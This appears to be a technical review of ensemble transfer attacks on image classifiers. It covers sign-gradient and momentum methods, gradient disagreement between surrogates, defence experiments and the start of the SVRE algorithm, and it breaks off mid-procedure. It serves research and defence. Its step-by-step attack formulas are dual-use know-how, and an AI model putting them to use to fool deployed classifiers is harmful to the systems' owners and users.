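# Gradient disagreement in ensemble transfer attacks: variance reduction, adaptive weights, conflict resolution and model sampling

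## How an attack on several surrogate models works

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. The classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "pug" or "viaduct". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and they noticed that an alteration computed on one network could also fool a second network trained on different photographs. This effect, called transfer, lets an attacker attack a classifier that they cannot inspect. They craft the image on their own models, called surrogate models, and then present it to the hidden one, called the target model.

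Several surrogates usually work better than one. But their gradients (the directions in which a small change to the image increases each model's loss most) disagree, and since about 2021 a group of methods has treated this disagreement as the main obstacle to transfer. Their reported success rates are higher than those of simple averaging. Many of these methods also use more computation per image, so it isn't obvious how much of the gain comes from handling the disagreement and how much from the extra computation. To separate the two, one needs to know how the simplest attack on several surrogates works and how much computation it takes.

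### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, they have neither. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest that Google Brain ran for the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017, divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker may probe the target by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead calls attacks with probing "gray-box" and keeps "black-box" for transfer attacks. In the usual transfer setting, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes explicitly, the attacker has full access to the surrogates but cannot query the target while crafting the image.

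Attackers use surrogates because gradients are so informative. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a single gradient shows whether raising each one would help or hurt the attack. Without gradients, the attacker has to find this out by trial and error. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a surrogate will do if it solves the same classification problem as the target and the attacker knows the surrogate's parameters. Such surrogates are easy to get for everyday photographs, because anyone can download trained classifiers.

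An attacker who can query the target can also train a surrogate on its answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries were enough to train surrogates for models hosted by Amazon and Google. Images crafted on those surrogates fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94% of the time.

### From one sign step to momentum

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $J(x,y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network. The attacker leaves the network alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

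$$\max_{x^*} J(x^*, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The constraint caps the change to any single pixel value. On photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories, the usual cap is $\epsilon = 16/255$, which means each red, green or blue value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 16 in either direction. The 2017 contest drew its caps at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and later papers have settled on the largest of these.

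Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved a simplified version of the problem. Suppose the loss is a linear function of the pixels near $x$. Then the best move within the cap is to push every value the full distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

This is the sign update, which ignores the size of each gradient component, so a pixel value that barely matters moves as far as one that matters a lot. The argument for why such small changes can do damage depends on the number of inputs. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. Since $n$ can be very large while $\epsilon$ stays fixed, many small changes to the inputs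 can add up to a large change in the output.

Networks are not linear over the whole allowed range, though, so one large step often misses the best perturbation. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced an iterative method that takes small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result to the cap.

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\}$$

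Taking many small steps instead of one helps against the surrogate but tends to hurt against other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) crafted images on Inception v3 and tested them on a related network, Inception v4. A single sign step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%. Ten small steps fooled the surrogate every time but the target on only 22.8% of images, because the images had become fitted to quirks of the surrogate.

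Their remedy was momentum, a standard device in network training. The attacker keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps along the sign of that total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values stops a step with an unusually large gradient from outweighing the others. The decay factor $\mu$ is normally 1, in which case $g$ is the sum of all the rescaled gradients so far. With $T$ steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, the image can't leave the allowed range. The attack is called the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), and most later work on ensembles builds on it. In the same test, MI-FGSM kept the success rate on the surrogate at 100% and raised the rate on Inception v4 to 48.8%.

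Why it works is less certain. Dong and colleagues found that successive steps agree more in direction, and they argued that this carries the image past poor maxima specific to one model. They also mentioned the possibility that steadier steps produce a larger total change in the image. This is plausible because, with $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, a pixel value reaches its maximum allowed change only if all $T$ steps push it in the same direction, so an attack whose steps keep reversing leaves part of the allowed change unused.

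### Several surrogates at once

The ensemble attack comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They reasoned that an image which fools several models at once has a better chance of fooling one more. With $K$ surrogates whose losses are $J_1, \dots, J_K$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x^*} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k J_k(x^*, y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1,$$

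under the same cap on pixel changes. Plain averaging sets every weight to $1/K$ and leaves it there for every step. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, labelled this baseline "Ens", and the name has stuck.

The attacker can average the surrogates' output probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did, or their logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities), or their losses, as in the formula above. The ensemble's gradient equals the mean of the surrogates' own gradients only if the attacker averages the losses. Averaging probabilities, for example, gives more weight to surrogates that are still confident of the correct label.

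The choice of what to average affects results. Dong and colleagues took four networks, held out each in turn as the target and ran MI-FGSM on the other three. Averaging logits beat averaging losses by 4.4 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the target. So a new method that beats averaging losses by five points may not beat averaging logits. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, since a surrogate with large gradients dominates a mean of gradients.

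*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that shows how much extra surrogates help. Images crafted with MI-FGSM on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, fooled the vision transformer ViT 14.5% of the time and another transformer, Swin, 28.1% of the time. Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and are built quite differently from convolutional networks. Adding three more convolutional surrogates raised the success rates to 32.2% on ViT and 65.3% on Swin. The approach is also used against frontier multimodal models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that the success of its attack on such models falls as surrogates are removed.

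### Targeted attacks and the success rate

The attacks described so far are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $y^*$ and needs the target model to give that label. The algorithm is almost the same, except that the attacker replaces $y$ with $y^*$ and takes steps that lower the loss instead of raising it.

Transfer is much harder when the attack aims for a chosen label. With a single surrogate, Liu and colleagues found that the chosen label carried over to another network for at most 4% of images. With four surrogates, it carried over for 11% to 46%. The ensemble images were more heavily distorted (an average change of about 30 per pixel value, against about 23), but adding distortion to the single-surrogate images had not improved their transfer. Similarity between the models probably explains much of the spread in the ensemble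 results. Three of the five networks were versions of ResNet, so when one of them was the target, the other two were among the surrogates. The rates for these targets were 38% to 46%. The rates were lower for VGG-16 (24%) and GoogLeNet (11%), which had no other version of their architecture among the surrogates.

Dong's team, which won both attack tracks of the 2017 contest, found that its targeted images did not transfer. According to Kurakin and colleagues, its targeted entry attacked several commonly used models directly. That entry scored 0.40 and the team's untargeted entry scored 0.78, on a scale where 1 means fooling every defence on every image.

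The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that the target misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. For $N$ images and a target model $f$, the untargeted version is

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^*) \neq y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Most papers compute it on the same test bed, which Wang and colleagues also use: 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, a cap of 16/255, and 10 steps of 1.6/255. For targeted attacks they allow 300 steps. The images go back to the 2017 contest. Its organisers collected photographs that no public dataset had used, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand.

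The test bed has known weaknesses. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for judging adversarial images with human raters, avoids the contest images, in part because some look doctored before anyone attacks them. It also says that the target should classify the clean image correctly to begin with, since otherwise the attacker collects successes "for free". The formula above counts such errors as successes. One target in the 2026 benchmark was trained on adversarial images as a defence, and the one-step sign attack, its repeated version and MI-FGSM all score between 39% and 41% on it. Most of those successes are probably images the network misclassifies even without an attack. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only images that every model in the study classified correctly.

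With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a lead of a point or two on one target is weak evidence by itself.

### Two budgets

The natural unit for measuring an attack's computation is the gradient computation, which is one forward and one backward pass through one surrogate. Plain averaging needs one gradient from every surrogate at each step, so running $K$ surrogates for $T$ steps takes $K \times T$ gradient computations. Four surrogates and the customary 10 steps take 40. The unit is a little crude, because a pass through a large network takes longer than a pass through a small one. It is still far better than counting steps, because a step can contain any number of gradient computations, and two 10-step attacks may therefore differ several times over in the work they do.

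The evidence for using an ensemble at all comes partly from comparisons with unequal computation. In the benchmark figures above, the attack on ResNet-50 alone used 10 gradient computations per image, while the attack on four surrogates used 40. Running 40 steps on the single surrogate seems unlikely to have closed the gap, because in tests by Dong and colleagues, the transfer rate of MI-FGSM held up as the number of steps rose to 10, but extra steps did not match the benefit of extra models. The benchmark doesn't include that 40-step run, which would have given both attacks the same number of gradient computations.

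The 2017 contest limited attacks to 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images, and entries used very different amounts of that time. The winning untargeted attack took a median of 423 seconds per batch. The fourth-placed one took 76 seconds and finished 1.3 points behind on a 100-point scale.

Target queries are counted separately from gradient computations, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other. One query is one image sent to the target to read its answer. A pure transfer attack uses no queries while crafting the image, whereas the substitutes for the Amazon and Google models needed 800 before the attack itself began. The attacker computes gradients in private on their own hardware, but queries go to a system whose owner can log them, charge for them or block them. A method that tunes its weights by querying the target has information that plain averaging lacks, so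 comparing the two is unfair even when both use the same amount of computing on the surrogates.

### The image as a trained model

Most attempts to improve on plain averaging start from an analogy between crafting an adversarial image and training a network. Dong and colleagues suggested it at the end of their paper, and Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) worked it out in full in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. The image's pixels correspond to the trained parameters, the surrogates to the training data, and the hidden target to the test data. Transfer then corresponds to generalisation, meaning good performance on data not used in training, and an image that fools only the surrogates has overfitted to them.

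The analogy with training suggests two ways to improve an attack. Training generalises better with a better optimiser or with more data; in an attack, momentum improves the optimiser, and extra surrogates act as more data. Lin and colleagues also tried to get the effect of more data without adding surrogates, by feeding rescaled copies of the image to a single surrogate and treating each copy as if it went to a new model. Xiong and colleagues applied the analogy to ensembles. Plain averaging corresponds to computing the gradient on the entire training set before every update, so an attack could instead use the many techniques developed for training on one example at a time.

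The comparison with training a model is imperfect. A training set may hold a million photographs, while an attack typically uses only four networks to determine 150,528 pixel values. Test data in ordinary machine learning also come from the same source as the training data, but the target model may not resemble the surrogates. In the 2026 benchmark, plain averaging over four convolutional surrogates fooled each of them on at least 99.4% of images, but fooled ViT on only 32.2%.

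## How much surrogate gradients disagree, and whether this limits transfer

Many attack papers say that adversarial images transfer poorly to unfamiliar models because the surrogates' gradients disagree. Xiong and colleagues argued that averaging ignores how much the gradients vary between models, so the image overfits the ensemble. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) starts from the same premise. By contrast, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) picks surrogates whose gradients are as different as possible.

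Disagreement between surrogate gradients is hard to assess partly because papers describe it in different terms. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that SVRE, the attack of Xiong and colleagues, uses gradient "variance". AdaEA, which Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) proposed in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, reduces "conflicts" by reducing "disparity". These terms can refer to different quantities, some of which weaken an averaged gradient much more than others.

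### Four kinds of disagreement

Write $g_k$ for the gradient of surrogate $k$'s loss at the current image, and $\bar g$ for the mean of all $K$ gradients. The usual measure of agreement between two gradients is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_a, g_b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}.$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

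**Near-orthogonality** means $\cos(g_a, g_b) \approx 0$. A small step along one gradient then barely changes the other model's loss, so it neither helps nor hurts the attack on that model.

**Gradient conflict** means $g_a \cdot g_b < 0$. A small step along one model's gradient then lowers the other model's loss, which undoes progress against that other model.

**Dominance by size** means $\|g_a\| \gg \|g_b\|$, whatever the angle. Take two perpendicular gradients, one ten times as long as the other. Their mean has a cosine of 0.995 with the long one and only 0.10 with the short one, so the second model has almost no influence on the attack's direction. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) called this "gradient domination" and found that it hampered existing attacks on ensembles. To fix it, they averaged the gradients' directions and discarded their lengths. They attacked the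 ensemble itself, with full access to its members, so their result concerns fooling every surrogate, not transfer to a hidden model.

**Gradient variance across models** is the average squared distance of the gradients from their mean:

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|g_k - \bar g\|^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|g_k\|^2 - \|\bar g\|^2 .$$

$V$ depends on both the directions and the lengths of the gradients. Two gradients of length 1 that point in opposite directions have $V = 1$, and so do two gradients of lengths 1 and 3 that point in the same direction. Only the first pair stalls the attack, because its mean is zero. High variance therefore doesn't by itself indicate a problem. It adds noise only when an attack uses one randomly chosen surrogate in place of the mean, since plain averaging computes $\bar g$ exactly.

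### What the measurements show

In 2016, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of five ImageNet networks and found it "close to 0" for every pair. Xiong and colleagues later published a heat map of the similarities for a single sampled image and called them "extremely low". Chen and colleagues made a similar map for a set of models that included both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They found that gradients were closer when the architectures were more alike, and very far apart between convolutional networks and transformers. This is consistent with Ravikumar and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer less well when the source and target have different architectures.

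A low cosine between two gradients should be compared with what chance would produce, because in a space with many dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $n$ is 150,528 and the standard deviation is about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.03 would therefore be more than eleven standard deviations above the chance average, even though it would look like zero on a heat map that runs from 0 to 1. For the 32 by 32 colour images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories, the standard deviation is larger, about 0.018.

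This baseline is a little too low, because gradients at neighbouring pixels are often related, which leaves fewer independent values than the pixel count suggests. A better control would compare one model's gradient on one photograph with another model's gradient on an unrelated photograph. Even if the true chance level were several times higher, a cosine of 0.03 would be hard to explain by chance.

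Xiong and colleagues also applied the sign function before computing their cosines, which is sensible because the attack itself uses signs. The cosine is then the share of pixel values on which two models' gradients agree in sign minus the share on which they disagree, so a cosine of 0.03 means agreement on 51.5% of values. Taking signs also shrinks small cosines, by about a third if the gradient values follow a bell curve, so some of the "extremely low" similarity comes from the way it was measured.

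Agreement between gradients can be real but weak. If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.03 with the target's, a short step along it raises the target's loss 3% as much as a step of the same length along the target's own gradient. That may be enough when the attack is allowed large pixel changes. Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and, separately, along a random perpendicular direction. Every network they tested misclassified the image after a smaller change along VGG-16's gradient. This is only one photograph, but the result is what one would expect if gradients with near-zero cosines still share a small component.

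The measurements give much less information about conflict. Chen and colleagues write that gradients sometimes point against each other. They describe the link between this and overfitting as proven, but Xiong and colleagues, whom they cite, had only argued for it. An average cosine near zero can hide a good deal of mild conflict. Suppose a pair of models has an average cosine of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across images. About a quarter of images would then have a negative inner product, though hardly any would have a strongly negative one. Determining how common conflict is would require the share and size of the negative values, which can't be read from an average.

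### Averaging gradients that are nearly perpendicular

Liu and colleagues noticed that a one-step attack on an ensemble failed to fool some of the ensemble's own members. They suggested that if the members' gradients are perpendicular, the ensemble's gradient must be almost perpendicular to each of them. This sounds right, but it isn't. Take four perpendicular gradients, each of length $L$. Then

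$$\bar g \cdot g_1 = \frac{L^2}{4}, \qquad \|\bar g\| = \frac{L}{2}, \qquad \cos(\bar g, g_1) = \frac{L^2/4}{(L/2)\,L} = \frac12 .$$

A cosine of 0.5 between the mean gradient and each surrogate's gradient is far above the 0.003 expected by chance. A small step along the mean raises each surrogate's loss half as fast as a step of the same length along that surrogate's own gradient. With $K$ surrogates the cosine is $1/\sqrt{K}$, so it falls slowly and is still 0.32 with ten models. Sign updates give a similar result. If the gradient values are normally distributed, then at a cosine of 0.5 the sign of the mean matches the sign of each surrogate's gradient on two thirds of pixel values, and the step produces half the first-order gain of a sign step on that surrogate's own gradient.

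So low similarity alone does not make averaging fail. To see what does, expand the inner product of the mean with one surrogate's gradient:

$$\bar g \cdot g_k = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\|g_k\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} g_j \cdot g_k\Big).$$

The mean lowers surrogate $k$'s loss only if the inner products of $g_k$ with the other gradients sum to less than $-\|g_k\|^2$. With two gradients of equal length, this can never happen. Even if their cosine is −0.5, their mean has a cosine of 0.5 with both. But if one is three times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.5 is enough for the mean to lower the loss of the surrogate with the shorter gradient. With four gradients of equal length, one surrogate's cosines with the other three would have to sum to less than −1, whereas the cosines reported in the literature are near zero. The main concerns are therefore cases where gradients both conflict and differ in length,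 or where one gradient is so long that the others have little effect on the mean.

Surrogate gradients can easily differ in size. When a network assigns the correct label a probability near 1, the standard cross-entropy loss is almost flat, so the surrogate furthest from being fooled may contribute the smallest gradient.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that equal weights can work well when the surrogates' updates are similar in size. They ran 100 iterations with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the typical size of recent gradients. They computed a separate Adam update for each of four surrogates and added the updates together, which roughly evens out the models' influence. The untargeted images reduced the accuracy of held-out networks to between 0% and 6%. Images crafted by the optimisation method on a single surrogate had reduced other networks' accuracy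 only to between 5% and 39%, despite being more heavily distorted. The ensemble attack therefore transferred very well even though the surrogates' gradients were nearly perpendicular. We can't attribute all of the improvement over the failed one-step attack to the rescaling, because the successful attack also took many more steps.

### Evidence from defences

None of this shows whether misaligned gradients limit transfer. Some of the best evidence comes from researchers trying to prevent transfer, because they can train models to have a chosen angle between their gradients and measure the effect on transfer.

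*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on images of handwritten digits. It trained eight pairs of networks to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The angle clearly affected transfer, with a median rate of about 92% for the parallel pairs and about 17% for the perpendicular pairs.

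Nearly all of that gap came from forcing the gradients together. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) also included pairs with ordinary training, which had transfer rates between 4% and 5%, compared with about 70% for parallel pairs and about 2% for perpendicular pairs. Pushing the gradients apart cut the ordinary rate roughly in half, but that rate was already very low and the error ranges overlap. This is roughly what the cosine measurements would suggest, since gradients that are already nearly perpendicular can't become much more so.

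The low rate for ordinary pairs also depends on the attack. That experiment used the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for a small perturbation just large enough to cause a misclassification. Ravikumar and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and measured transfer between them. About 90% of images from a repeated sign attack transferred, compared with about 4% of Carlini–Wagner images that stopped just past the decision boundary. When the Carlini–Wagner attack had to reach a high-confidence wrong answer, 83% transferred. The networks were trained in the same way throughout, so the increase from 4% to 83% came from pushing the images further and can't be explained by the similarity of the networks' gradients on the original photographs.

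Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, turned gradient misalignment into a defence for a whole ensemble. They defined the ensemble's coherence as the largest cosine between any two of its members' gradients. A maximum is awkward to train against, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation, the gradient alignment loss:

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big).$$

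Training minimises the members' average classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this term, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The target was an ensemble of five networks trained this way. The attacker knew the target's architecture and training data and crafted images on five ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture.

For ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with perturbations capped at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the repeated sign attack left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and a diversely trained one with 67.7%. Diverse training lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%. Taken alone, these results strongly support the idea that misalignment blocks transfer. The advantage was smaller against the momentum attack, MI-FGSM, where diverse training raised accuracy from 10.2% to 50.0% at a cap of 0.03, but only from 6.3% to 11.7% at a cap of 0.09. Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained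 the diverse ensembles partly on images with added noise, which may have helped for reasons unrelated to the angle between gradients.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, later got worse results with Diversity Training. They trained three ResNet-20 networks with its gradient alignment loss, using the recommended settings, and measured transfer from each member to the others. Between two of the three, more than 80% of adversarial images still transferred. Their own defence, which trains each member on images that carry features to which the other members are vulnerable, reduced the rate to between 3% and 6%. Diversity Training still came second among the four methods they compared, so it had some benefit, but a penalty on cosines evidently doesn't guarantee that adversarial images stop transferring.

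### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) explains how this can happen. A gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image, and an attack moves some distance away. Two models can have perpendicular gradients at the original photograph and still have decision boundaries that run close together, so one perturbation crosses both. To rule this out, the gradients must also change slowly. A model is $\beta$-smooth if, for any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ and any label $y$,

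$$\|\nabla_x J(x_1, y) - \nabla_x J(x_2, y)\| \le \beta\, \|x_1 - x_2\| .$$

A small $\beta$ means that what holds at the original image still roughly holds a few steps later. The paper proves a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a targeted attack transfers from one model, $F$, to another, $G$. The upper bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1 + \bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}.$$

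Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the two models' average losses on clean images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen label on a clean image. $B$ limits the length of the gradients, $\epsilon$ limits the length of the perturbation, and $\bar S$ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. The bound applies only when the perturbation is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

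Similarity enters only through the square root, so going from parallel gradients ($\bar S = 1$) to perpendicular ones ($\bar S = 0$) reduces the bracket only from 2 to about 1.71. Long gradients or a large $\beta$ can easily outweigh this reduction. The lower bound also rises with similarity, and the two bounds move closer together as the models become smoother. Gradient similarity is therefore a good guide to transfer only between smooth models.

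The accompanying experiments support this. With a penalty on cosines alone, an ensemble on CIFAR-10 kept 56.1% accuracy against a single sign step with a cap of 0.02, but a 50-step attack with half that cap reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. When training also penalised large gradients near each image, accuracy under the 50-step attack was 50.5%. On handwritten digits, the same addition raised accuracy from 0.0% to 93.0% with a cap of 0.1. These were white-box attacks on the whole ensemble, so they test transfer between members only indirectly. A separate test of transfer from member to member again showed that Diversity Training had not made such transfer low.

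*TRS* also penalises the absolute value of the cosine, which favours near-orthogonal gradients and discourages opposite ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi had penalised the cosine itself and called −1 the ideal for two models. Two models with exactly opposite gradients contradict each other, which *TRS* warns makes their behaviour erratic.

### When disagreement among surrogates helps

The defence experiments show that transfer suffers when the gradients of an attacker's surrogate and the target are misaligned, at least if both models are smooth. A little more algebra shows that this doesn't imply transfer suffers when surrogates disagree with one another, although attack papers often use it as a reason to worry about such disagreement.

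Suppose all gradients have the same length. Let each surrogate's gradient have cosine $t$ with the target's gradient, and cosine $c$ with every other surrogate's. Then the mean of $K$ surrogate gradients satisfies

$$\cos(\bar g, g_{\text{target}}) = \frac{t}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (K-1)\,c}{K}}} .$$

If each surrogate gradient has a cosine of $t = 0.05$ with the target gradient, averaging four surrogates raises the cosine to 0.063 when their cosine with each other is $c = 0.5$, and to 0.10 when they are perpendicular ($c = 0$). For a fixed similarity to the target, disagreement among the surrogates improves the average because the parts specific to each surrogate partly cancel, while the parts they share with the target add up. This first-order calculation at a single image shows that low similarity among surrogates is not a defect in itself, but it can't predict success rates after ten steps.

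However, $t$ and $c$ tend to rise and fall together. Three versions of ResNet have relatively similar gradients, and if the target is also a ResNet, each of them is relatively close to it too. Replacing two of them with unrelated architectures would lower $c$, but it would probably lower $t$ as well. If the target is a transformer, the same replacement could improve transfer considerably. Since the attacker doesn't know the target, varied surrogates are partly a protection against guessing its architecture wrong.

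Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, make a more general case for variety. They imagine a whole population of models from which the surrogates and the target come, and write $L_P(z)$ for the average loss of that population on an adversarial example $z$, which pairs an image $x$ with its correct label $y$. The transferability error $TE(z)$ is the gap between $L_P(z)$ and the highest value that any permitted image, $z^*$, could reach. Let $f(x)$ be a model's output, $\bar f(x)$ its average over the population, and let the loss be the squared error $(f(x) - y)^2$. The average of a squared error equals the squared error of the average plus the variance, so

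$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - \underbrace{(\bar f(x) - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\, f(x)}_{\text{diversity}} .$$

Both terms reduce the error, so an attack transfers better when the average prediction is badly wrong and, for a given average, when the models' predictions are more spread out. An attacker generally can't maximise both at once. Yao and colleagues use this trade-off to interpret a split in the field. SVRE and AdaEA try to reduce variation between models, which may increase vulnerability but reduce diversity, while other methods deliberately add variation. Yao and colleagues favour more diverse surrogates.

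There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, their diversity is the variance of predictions on the finished image, whereas SVRE and AdaEA act on gradients during the attack. Yao and colleagues think the two are probably related but leave the question to future work. Second, a higher average loss does not always mean a higher success rate. Suppose the correct label is +1 and two models both output −1 on an adversarial image. Both are wrong, and the average squared error is 4. If they instead output −3 and +1, the average prediction is unchanged and the average squared error rises to 8, with the increase due entirely to diversity, but the attack now fools only one of the two models.

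The diversity term was also small in practice. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on three image datasets and used them to attack a ResNet-18. As the attack took more steps, the variance stayed at roughly a tenth of the loss. When they added more surrogates on CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell, but it was only about a hundredth of vulnerability, and the success rate still rose. So in these tests, nearly all of the improvement came from increasing the models' average loss.

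Choosing surrogates whose gradients disagree is therefore reasonable, but it needs a second criterion. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* computes the average gradient cosine for every pair of candidates and starts with the least similar pair. It then repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest cosine with any model already chosen is lowest. This procedure lowers $c$ in the formula above but does not account for $t$. It would readily select a candidate whose gradient is mostly noise, because noise is nearly perpendicular to every other gradient, including the target's.

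## Variance-reduced updates: the SVRE attack

Xiong and colleagues designed the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack, or SVRE, to deal with gradient variance, and later papers on ensemble attacks routinely use it as a baseline. SVRE adapts a method for training models, where the gradient of one randomly chosen example is a noisy estimate of the average over all examples. The attack did considerably better than plain averaging in their tests. It is much less clear that variance reduction was the reason, because plain averaging over a few surrogates has no such noise.

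### Correcting a noisy gradient with a stored average

Training a model with parameters $w$ on $n$ examples means minimising their average loss, $P(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \psi_i(w)$. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all $n$ examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient of one randomly chosen example, which takes $1/n$ as much computation and is correct on average. But the individual gradients vary around their mean, and this sampling variance keeps the parameters fluctuating around the minimum unless the steps keep shrinking, and small steps slow training.

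Johnson and Zhang (2013), in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction*, found a way to keep the steps large. Their method, stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), saves a copy of the parameters from time to time, the snapshot $\tilde w$, and computes the exact average gradient $\tilde\mu$ there. For the next $m$ steps it picks an example $i$ at random and uses

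$$v = \nabla\psi_i(w) - \big(\nabla\psi_i(\tilde w) - \tilde\mu\big).$$

The bracket is the difference between example $i$'s gradient and the average gradient at the snapshot. If that difference is about the same at $w$, subtracting the bracket leaves a gradient close to the true average. The brackets for all $n$ examples sum to zero, so $v$ equals $\nabla P(w)$ on average, which makes it an unbiased estimate.

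Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate. Let $X$ be one component of the chosen example's gradient at the current point and $Y$ the same component at the snapshot. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y + \mathbb{E}[Y]) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Defazio and Bottou (2018) explain in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* that the correction helps only if $X$ and $Y$ are sufficiently correlated. If both have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the corrected variance is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The correction therefore eliminates the variance at $\rho = 1$, leaves it unchanged at $\rho = 0.5$, doubles it at $\rho = 0$, and quadruples it at $\rho = -1$.

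SVRG therefore relies on the current point staying close to the snapshot. Johnson and Zhang proved that it converges quickly when the overall loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, because the current point and the snapshot then approach the same minimum and the variance shrinks to zero. For neural networks, they suggested starting close to a local minimum. A round of $m$ steps takes $2m + n$ gradient computations, and their graphs compare SVRG with SGD by gradient computations rather than steps.

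### The algorithm step by step

SVRE applies SVRG to the image, with the $K$ surrogates as the training examples. The attack has $T = 10$ outer steps, each with an inner loop of $M$ steps. An outer step starts from the current image $x_t$ and works as follows:

1. Compute the ensemble's gradient at $x_t$ and store it as $g^{\text{ens}}$.
2. Make a working copy of the image, $\tilde x_0 = x_t$, and set an inner running total $\tilde G_0$ to zero.
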